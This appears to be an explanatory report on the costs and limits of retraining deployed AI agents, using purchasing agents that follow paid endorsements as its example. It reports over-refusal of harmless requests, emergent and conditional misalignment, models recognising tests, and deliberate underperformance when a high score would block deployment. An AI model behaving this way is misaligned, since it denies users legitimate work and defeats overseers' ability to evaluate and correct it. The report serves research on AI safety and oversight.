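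Pretraining could be a bigger concern. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but up to 3% worse at following instructions afterwards. Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive, so a change of the same size destroyed more of what the model knew. This corresponds to higher curvature in the single-weight example. Smaller changes did less damage, but the model also learned less from them.

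Springer and colleagues did not see this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the effect depends on the number of tokens per parameter, the largest models may be well below the level at which it appears, because the small model was trained on 3,000 tokens per parameter. But companies that train small models on very large amounts of text, to make them cheap to run, may find them harder to correct.

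### Many corrections in a row

Corrections can add up to serious damage even if each one does little harm. If each correction removed 1% of the agents' remaining ability at some other job, 20 corrections would remove about 18% of the original ability. Later training can also undo earlier corrections. Agents that learned to ignore paid endorsements in March might start following them again after an unrelated update in June, so the distributor should keep testing for old faults.

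Reinforcement learning does not reliably prevent new training from erasing old abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that works with images and text on five tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts. With the best standard reinforcement learning method, accuracy averaged 70.1% when each task was tested just after training on it, but 55.9% when all five were tested at the end. With fine-tuning, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found less forgetting partly because they used old datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining and could therefore retain more easily.

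They also explain why a common safeguard fails. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the old model, but it measures that distance on the new task. Forgetting depends on how the model changes on old tasks, and the two distances are close only if the tasks are similar. For answers of H tokens scored between 0 and 1, the loss of accuracy on an old task can be no more than

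√(H × D / 2),

where D is the average KL divergence per token on that old task. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and D is only 0.0001, the limit is already 22 percentage points. Most changes would do much less harm than this, but small differences can accumulate over a long answer.

Luo and colleagues propose marking the weights that moved most during each task and penalising further changes to them. The method needs no old data, unlike replay. Accuracy at the end of the sequence rose to 67.3%, with almost no loss of ability to learn each new task. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped. These results are a little hard to reconcile with the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight movements predict forgetting poorly, though measuring how far the weights moved overall is different from identifying which ones to protect.

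Self-distillation can also fail over a longer sequence of subjects. In *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a version that learns from feedback raised a model's mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for a standard method of reinforcement learning. After training on three more subjects, the model scored 34.4% on mathematics and only 9.9% on tool use. With another version, in which the teacher was updated along with the student, scores fell almost to zero after the third subject. The student had learned the teacher's small mistakes, and the updated teacher then taught them back to it. Reinforcement learning was slower, but the final model scored higher than the original in every category.

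In the same experiments, training on a single subject mostly improved performance on very similar and very different tasks, while the largest losses were on tasks that were somewhat related. A correction about endorsements might therefore harm the agents' reading of warranties and product reviews more than their arithmetic.

New methods continue to reduce these losses. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to express new knowledge in terms of skills the model already has. In their best case, with a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut the worst performance drop during a series of updates from 42.4 points to 7.1. A seven-point drop would still be a serious regression in a purchasing agent.

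A developer can avoid much of the accumulation by keeping the training data for every correction and, each time a new one is needed, retraining the same earlier model on all the data together. The corrections then no longer overwrite one another, but the developer still needs replay or on-policy training to protect the model's other abilities. The twentieth run, with 20 datasets the size of the endorsement patch, would cost 2,500 dollars in compute. All 20 runs together would cost about 26,000 dollars, a little over 1% of the 2 million dollars assumed for one full correction. Each run also produces a new model that needs a complete evaluation.

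## What corrective training costs in capability and what it changes by accident

Before accepting a corrected model, the distributor needs to know how much worse its purchasing agents have become at their other work and whether the correction changed behaviour unrelated to the fault. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly in models they trained to refuse harmful requests.

### The alignment tax

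Researchers call the capability that a model loses when a developer trains it to behave as wanted the alignment tax. Amanda Askell and colleagues first studied it in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the difference between two scores:

tax = score before safety training − score after it.

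If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax. The result depends on which tests the developer chooses. For example, AI purchasing agents that had become worse at forecasting demand might show no tax on a mathematics test.

OpenAI ran into this problem when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that reinforcement learning made the model worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, a form of replay. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests, but labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A stronger penalty for moving away from the old model worked less well, because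 it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost scores.

### A larger tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. The refusals came after a short, fixed line of thought in one version of the data and after long reasoning in the other. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 new harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

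| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model after short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model after refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it was before it learned to reason. This loss of ability was a far bigger drawback than the expense, since the training took ten minutes on eight chips and would have cost about 4 dollars at 3 dollars per chip-hour.

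Results with other models varied. Training on the refusals with long reasoning lowered one model's score on a test of graduate-level science by eight percentage points without making it any safer. It lowered another model's score by only one point, perhaps because a related model had written the refusals, but made that model only slightly safer.

Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work has found a smaller loss of capability, and in some cases none. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, start from the observation that a model's first few words mostly determine whether it refuses. When they compared a model's choice of tokens with and without an instruction to be safe, the difference was greatest in the first ten tokens and faded after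 about thirty. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model equally on every token of the answer, so it also disturbs reasoning that has little to do with refusing.

One remedy is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is a fixed copy of the model. Instead of a demonstration, the teacher receives an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Training changes little where teacher and student already agree. The instruction has to work well on the teacher. Instructions that turned the largest number of unsafe answers into safe ones also produced the safest students.

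| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 → 48.0 | 65.9% → 15.4% | 1.7% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 → 72.0 | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 → 86.6 | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 → 60.9 | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.7% → 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 → 71.8 | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.3% → 4.1% |

By this measure, two of the five models lost no capability, and only the smallest lost more than about one point. But averages can hide losses here too. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose only because it became much better at programming tests. Its score on graduate-level science fell from 58.8 to 56.6.

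Other researchers freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning during safety training or, as in *SAVeR²*, choose training questions of moderate difficulty. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### Excessive refusal

All five models in the table refused more harmless requests after training. A model that refuses a job it can do is no more useful to its principal than one that can't do it, but reasoning tests don't measure this loss.

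The problem is common in finished models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.84) between how well models refused harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that sounded risky. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but gave a real answer to only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Anthropic reports a similar trade-off on programming tasks related to computer security, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

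Some refusals come from classifiers, which are filters separate from the model that block requests or answers. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 to block some harmless uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin. A developer can adjust a classifier without changing the model's weights, but a model that has learned to refuse too much may need more corrective training.

Suppose the distributor's agents place ten forbidden orders a day, which cost 500 dollars each, and a correction stops them all. But the agents now also refuse 1% of legitimate orders, because the correction made them suspicious of any praise on a supplier's page, even in honest customer reviews. Staff have to place those 1,000 orders a day by hand. If that costs 5 dollars an order, the refusals cost 5,000 dollars a day, as much as the correction saves. Evaluators who counted only forbidden orders would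 conclude that the correction had fully succeeded.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice, and talked of harming people and taking over the world. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. They did not find it in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

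The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for producing interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of the misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal signals down into many "features", few of which are active at any moment. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one and kept the ten that changed the model's behaviour most. The most influential is normally active on text that quotes morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening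 it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

Training a model on bad code can also make it misbehave in unrelated ways. This may be because the model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on bad code would strengthen a malicious character, since that makes bad code more probable, and would strengthen the character's other habits too. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment.

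Some of the labels in a corrective dataset will be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, a level at which behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. Developers could therefore monitor such features during corrective training for early signs of misalignment.

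Misconduct can also spread through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. This complicates the use of a model's own answers to protect it from forgetting. If the faulty purchasing agents write the examples for their own correction, checking each example for forbidden orders may not keep the fault out.

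Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so the large models that firms would want for difficult work may be the most susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in training, and in five of seven cases they could stop early enough to avoid it while the model still learned at least 90% of the task. OpenAI does not let customers save the intermediate versions of GPT-4o needed for this, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the size of the training steps for that model. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the performance on the task. A developer should therefore stop training once the agents have learned the correction, even if more training would slightly improve their performance on it.

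### When reversal is cheap and when it hides the fault

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that in three smaller open models, a second round of training on good examples left little broad misalignment in most cases, whether or not the examples came from the subject that had caused it.

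If these results held for the distributor, it could repair a broad change in its agents' conduct for a few dollars, without knowing exactly which data had caused the change. But the original narrow fault might remain, so the distributor would still need training examples about endorsements.

An easy retraining fix becomes hazardous when it removes misaligned behavior only on ordinary tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure-code training data, such as by asking for the answer as a Python string.

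Mixing the good and bad examples had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when it had to answer in a code template. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned from ordinary recipes and from fish recipes that contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

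Developers sometimes try to prevent this misalignment with inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case. Training is then less likely to teach the model that it is a malicious character. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this works on standard tests, but they found that prompts resembling the added statement could bring the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker, but still present, when training used the models' own answers or examples with written reasoning.

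*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds a reason for caution about fast reversals. The almost immediate recovery its models seemed to make after a handful of good examples depended on superficial properties of the training text. After the researchers evened out these properties without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back.

A purchasing agent that learned from web pages to follow endorsements might, after retraining, ignore them on the developer's test pages but still follow them in a supplier's emailed catalogue. The developer should test the agent in the formats where the fault first appeared and in formats the correction didn't cover.

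### Whether corrections last

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation of why later training can undo a correction. They compare a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from. A large dataset acts like a stiff spring and a small one like a weak spring. When new training pulls on the model, most of the stretching happens in the weak spring:

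size of dataset A × change on A = size of dataset B × change on B.

If a model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and corrected with 100 million, later training would disturb the correction 100,000 times as much as the model's general knowledge. This estimate comes from a simplified theory that treats models as programs for compressing text, so the exact ratio deserves little trust.

Ji and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training were safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline slowed as the models approached their behaviour before safety training. Safety also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining, though the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

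These models reverted because Ji and colleagues deliberately trained them in the opposite direction. Ordinary updates would not usually do that, but they could by accident. For example, if the developer later trained the purchasing agents on records of their past orders, those records would include forbidden orders that nobody had noticed.

Reversion may also help explain why emergent misalignment is so easy to correct. In those experiments, the bad behaviour came from a small, recent dataset and had much less training behind it than the good behaviour. A few good examples may have been enough to make the model revert. If a fault dates from pretraining or from a long run of reinforcement learning, reversion would work against the correction. The 120 examples that corrected GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to correct such a fault.

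### Models that recognise tests

Developers use tests to check whether a correction has worked, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than at work. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer does not share. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved.

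*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) later traced this habit through o3's training. During reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not been trained on any such tests. It also reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor its work, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

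Later training, which included alignment training, had very uneven effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, the model learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as a block on its deployment. Deliberate underperformance in that test rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of attempts, and metagaming more than doubled.

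Even the large improvement on the first test is ambiguous. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on ways to distinguish the two. Penalising such thoughts directly could make them harder to detect, as can happen with lie detectors. In 2026 Apollo Research and Anthropic also reported models that reasoned during training about how that training would change their later behaviour.

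Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's recent conversations with Codex. The distributor could reduce the problem by checking real orders after the corrected agents return to work, because those orders contain no signs of a test.

### A worthwhile correction that a firm may refuse

The firm that has to accept a correction may not want it, even when it is known to work. Suppose a correction stops nine of the ten forbidden orders a day but makes the agents refuse 0.5% of legitimate orders, or 500 a day. If each forbidden order does 500 dollars of harm and each needless refusal costs 5 dollars, the correction prevents 4,500 dollars of harm a day and costs 2,500 dollars. Counting everyone's gains and losses, it is worth 2,000 dollars a day.

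However, the distributor may not bear all of the harm. When an agent follows a paid endorsement, part of the loss falls on honest suppliers who would otherwise have won the order. If B is the total harm prevented, C the cost of the lost performance and s the share of the harm that the firm bears, the firm gains from the correction only if

s × B > C.

In this example, retraining would benefit the distributor only if s, its share of the harm, were more than 56%. If it bore only a fifth of the harm, retraining would save it 900 dollars a day but lose it 2,500, so it would prefer to keep the faulty agents.

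Ouyang and colleagues similarly argued in their work on InstructGPT that an alignment tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned, and that developers may not adopt a technique with a high tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of adding a technique to existing training as part of the tax, so developers may not use a correction even if it doesn't reduce capability. For the distributor that bears a fifth of the harm, the correction would pay for itself only if the developer reduced needless refusals from 0.5% of orders to below 0.18%. Alternatively, the suppliers who lose business could make the distributor bear more of the harm, for example by claiming compensation.

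## What developers can retrain and what deploying firms can

A firm that deploys an AI model may be unable to correct it, because most such firms use a model that another company trained. A distributor, for example, can see the orders its agents place, but the developer holds the weights that produce them.

### Three kinds of access

Many firms rent a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, and send it requests over a network. Some developers of closed models also sell a fine-tuning service. The customer supplies examples or a reward, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. Other developers publish their weights, which anyone with enough chips can download and train.

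| What the firm can do | Closed model | Closed model with fine-tuning service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train an add-on | No | On selected models | Yes |
| Train all the weights | No | Rarely | Yes, with enough chips |
| See the original training data | No | No | Only if the developer publishes them |
| Inspect internal signals | No | No | Yes |

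The developer of a closed model can do all five, and the last two are very important for diagnosis. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward by comparing answers from its own training runs. A customer with the same complaint would have seen only the model's output. Customers of closed models also can't build a lie detector from internal signals or monitor the features that give early warning of emergent misalignment.

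Having the machines on site makes little difference to this. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) explains that customers have been able to run Claude in their own data centres since December 2026. The customer provides space and power, while AWS, Amazon's cloud company, installs and operates the machines. Confidential data stays on the premises, and Anthropic does not see those customers' requests or Claude's answers, so if Claude starts following paid endorsements there, Anthropic will find out only if a customer notices and reports it.

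### What the main services allow in late 2026

Fine-tuning services for the best-known closed models have become scarcer. OpenAI is closing its own in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. New customers lost access in May 2026, and customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it in July. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new training job, but existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only model available for that method, and the company scheduled o4-mini for shutdown in October 2026.

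Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its API, the interface that programs use to reach Claude, although Anthropic's *Glossary* invites interested customers to ask. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. It was the only Claude model on Bedrock's list of models that customers could fine-tune. Bedrock accepts no new training jobs on a model that is nearing retirement, and Claude 3 Haiku reached that stage in March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

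The table shows what three cloud services offered for closed models in mid-2026. It draws on documentation from Google Cloud, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Preference pairs are pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

| Service | Closed models | Training methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Demonstrations, preference pairs, reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on 3.5 Flash only |
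| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Demonstrations and preference pairs, or reinforcement learning on o4-mini and GPT-5 | GPT-5 for approved customers only |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's own Nova models | Demonstrations, or reinforcement learning on Nova 2 Lite | Small choice of models |

Bedrock's list also included seven of Meta's Llama models in July, but by the end of September none accepted new training jobs. Amazon gives customers unusually deep access to some of its own closed models. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces Customization for Amazon Nova Models with Ready-to-Use SageMaker Recipes* describes a service that includes continued pretraining.

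A firm that depends on a provider's fine-tuning service can lose the ability to correct its agents when the provider changes models. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product asked Google in April 2026 for a timeline. Google was due to shut that model down in June, and the customer could not yet fine-tune any of the model's successors.

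### What a customer's fine-tuning can reach

Suppose the distributor wants to train its agents, which run on Gemini 3.5 Flash, to ignore paid endorsements. It could write 300 purchasing tasks, some with endorsements and some without, and record the right supplier for each. Google's service would train a LoRA add-on by reinforcement learning, scoring the agents' choices against the recorded answers. Google suggests using dozens to a few hundred tasks for this method. The distributor can combine up to 16 scoring rules, so it could also penalise needless refusals and overpriced orders.

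Training costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company automatically pauses a job when its cost reaches 5,000 dollars, which is what the forbidden orders cost the distributor in a day. Running the corrected model may cost more. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists the price of using a fine-tuned Gemini 3 or later model as 1.5 times that of the original. If the distributor had been spending 10,000 dollars a day on the model, or ten cents per order, the higher price would cancel the saving from even a perfect correction.

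LoRA can match full fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, so the add-on's small size is not a serious limitation either. The choice of training method matters more. Google recommends training on demonstrations for tasks such as formatting and classification, and leaves the model's reasoning out of that training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a reasoning model this way can reduce its accuracy.

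Customers get some of the tools that help limit side effects. Google Cloud lets them set the size of the add-on, the number of passes through the data and the size of the training steps, as described in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Both Google and Microsoft save intermediate versions of the model, so a customer can go back to one from before any emergent misalignment appeared.

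But a customer can train only against the unwanted behavior itself. If the agents trust endorsements because of a reward in the developer's training, only the developer can remove that reward, and the distributor may have to repeat its correction on the next model.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning by customers can also undo some of the developer's work. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers. This raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from about 5% to about a third. Just ten deliberately harmful examples did more damage. But even a customer with no bad intentions could weaken the model's safety training without noticing, because testing the skill the customer trained for would not reveal the change.

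Qi and a second group of colleagues suggested in 2024 that this happens because safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Even a model without safety training will usually carry on refusing once its answer begins with "I cannot help". Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. Suppose a model begins 98% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. If harmless examples then teach it to start by helping, and refusals fall to 70%, harmful answers rise from 2% to 30%, although the model has learned nothing new about harmful subjects. Fu and colleagues' 2026 findings about the first ten tokens of an answer fit this explanation.

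Qi and colleagues tested two defences suggested by this explanation. A developer can train the model on answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then turn into refusals, so that its safety no longer depends on the opening words. A fine-tuning service can also limit how far a customer's training may change the first few tokens. Both defences made models considerably harder to corrupt, but not impossible. Services can also add safety checks. When a customer pauses a training job on one of OpenAI's models, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it lets the customer use the unfinished version. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such evaluations can miss misconduct that appears only in unusual contexts.

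So if the distributor trains its agent to ignore endorsements, the agent might also become more willing to help a dishonest employee fake an invoice. Much of that harm could fall on other people, so the developer has good reason to check or restrict customers' training. A developer might also close its service for commercial reasons, such as low demand.

### Who pays for a shared fix

When only the developer can correct a fault, its customers have to persuade it to do so. Suppose a fault costs each of 100 firms 50,000 dollars a month, and the developer could fix it for 2 million dollars. Together the firms lose 5 million dollars a month, so the fix would pay for itself in 12 days. But a firm that paid for the fix alone would need 40 months to recover the money, and by then it would probably be using a different model.

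If n firms share the cost and expect to use the model for m more months, they gain n × m × 50,000 dollars. They break even when

n × m = 40.

With a year ahead of them, four firms would be enough to fund the correction, because each would pay 500,000 dollars and save 600,000. But a corrected model helps every customer, including the 96 that paid nothing, so each of the four would do better by waiting for others to pay. One remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each firm promises 50,000 dollars but pays only if 40 firms sign. This protects firms from paying for a correction that never happens, though each would still prefer that 40 others sign so that it could benefit without paying.

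The developer could simply pay for the fix itself, but it counts only the losses that reach its own accounts. It should act if

months × (profit it would otherwise lose + liability it would otherwise pay) > cost of the fix.

Suppose each firm pays the developer 100,000 dollars a month, half of it profit. If the fault would drive away five of the 100 firms, the developer would lose 250,000 dollars a month in profit, so a fix that kept those firms would recover its cost in eight months. If no firm would leave, the developer gains nothing by fixing the fault, even though it costs customers 60 million dollars a year.

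Customers leave only if they notice the fault and expect another model to be better, which may be why developers respond so differently to different faults. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to users and embarrassing for OpenAI, which withdrew the update within days. A purchasing agent that occasionally follows a paid endorsement produces orders that look normal, so few customers would complain.

The developer could also sell the correction as an add-on. If 80 firms each paid 25,000 dollars a month, the developer would recover its 2 million in the first month and each buyer would still save 25,000. The other 20 firms would keep a fault that the developer could fix for them at almost no extra cost. Customers might also resent paying to repair a defective product, and a developer that profits from repairs has less reason to prevent defects.

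A fine-tuning service lets firms correct a model without waiting for the developer or for one another. If a firm can do this for $30,000, it recovers the money in less than a month. All 100 firms would spend $3 million on work that the developer could have done once for $2 million, and each would have to test its own version for damage, but this is still far better than losing $5 million a month. When OpenAI stops accepting training jobs, its customers will lose this option for its closed models unless they can get it through another service, such as Microsoft's.

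### Customers who want opposite corrections

Some customers may want the developer to leave the fault alone. Suppose 60 of the 100 firms want agents to ignore anything a supplier has paid for. The other 40 buy electrical parts and rely on safety certificates, which suppliers also pay for. The correction would save the 60 firms 50,000 dollars a month each, or 3 million in total, but cost the other 40 90,000 dollars a month each, or 3.6 million in total.

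Economists use the term common agency when several principals try to influence one agent, in this case the developer. B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the theory in 1986. In one version, each principal offers the agent a payment for every option. If those offers reflect what the options are worth to each principal, the agent earns most by choosing the option with the greatest total value after subtracting its own costs. Here the developer would leave the model alone, because the correction would reduce total value by 600,000 dollars a month. In a vote, the 60 firms would win and the developer would make the correction.

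Real customers rarely bid for changes to a model. They pay a standard price and can complain or leave, so the developer is likely to listen to those who would take the most revenue with them. If the 60 firms are large accounts, the developer may make the correction even though its customers lose overall. Even proper bidding would leave out the honest suppliers who lose orders to paid endorsements, because they are not the developer's customers.

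Some of these conflicts come from a badly designed correction. Agents that could tell a safety certificate from an advertisement would suit all 100 firms, but the developer would need better training data and probably more time to train them. If customers really want different things, the developer can serve each group with a separate add-on. This works for a preference between suppliers, but less well for behavior the developer requires in every customer's agents, such as refusing to help with fraud.

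### What the EU AI Act requires

The law can make a developer bear more of the cost of a fault. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

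Under the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer must monitor the system in use. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system for the time being. The Act does not require deployers to retrain anything, and most of them lack the ability to do so.

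Ordinary purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk duties would not oblige anyone to correct the distributor's agents. They would apply if the same model screened applicants for the distributor's warehouse jobs. The duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

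Suspension is also expensive. If the distributor stopped all its purchasing agents and had staff place the 100,000 daily orders at 5 dollars each, it would spend 500,000 dollars a day to avoid 5,000 dollars of harm from forbidden orders. A deployer facing that expense has a strong incentive not to look closely for reasons to suspend its agents.

A firm becomes a provider itself if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

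Hardly any correction would come close to the threshold. If the distributor's model, with 100 billion active parameters, was trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2 × 10²⁴. The $125 endorsement patch uses 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/33,000 of the threshold, and even a million reinforcement learning attempts would use only 1/250. The rule therefore leaves firms free to correct their own agents. But the experiments on refusals show that training can greatly change a model's behavior with very little compute, so the threshold is a poor measure of how much a modification matters.

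### Downloadable weights as an answer

A firm with its own copy of the weights can correct the model without having to persuade anyone else. It can train on any data it chooses, look for the fault in the model's internal signals, and keep a corrected version for as long as it wants. Amazon (2026) presented its first open-weight model, Ergo, as a way for customers to control their AI. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can run Ergo on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

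The firm usually has to accept a weaker model. On tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4%, compared with 85.3% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. If results on purchasing were similar, switching would raise the failure rate from about 15% to 35%, an increase far larger than the fault it would remove, which affects one order in 10,000. But Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on the same tasks, including GPT-5.5, which scored 55.3%, so a firm that was content with GPT-5.5 would have gained both capability and control by switching.

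Ergo is also large. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reports that it has 1.1 trillion parameters and quotes TechCrunch's doubts that it will be easy to run at first. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 2.2 terabytes of memory, or 28 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting those chips at 3 dollars an hour each would cost about 61,000 dollars a month. Full fine-tuning needs roughly ten times as many chips, although a small patch would use them only briefly.

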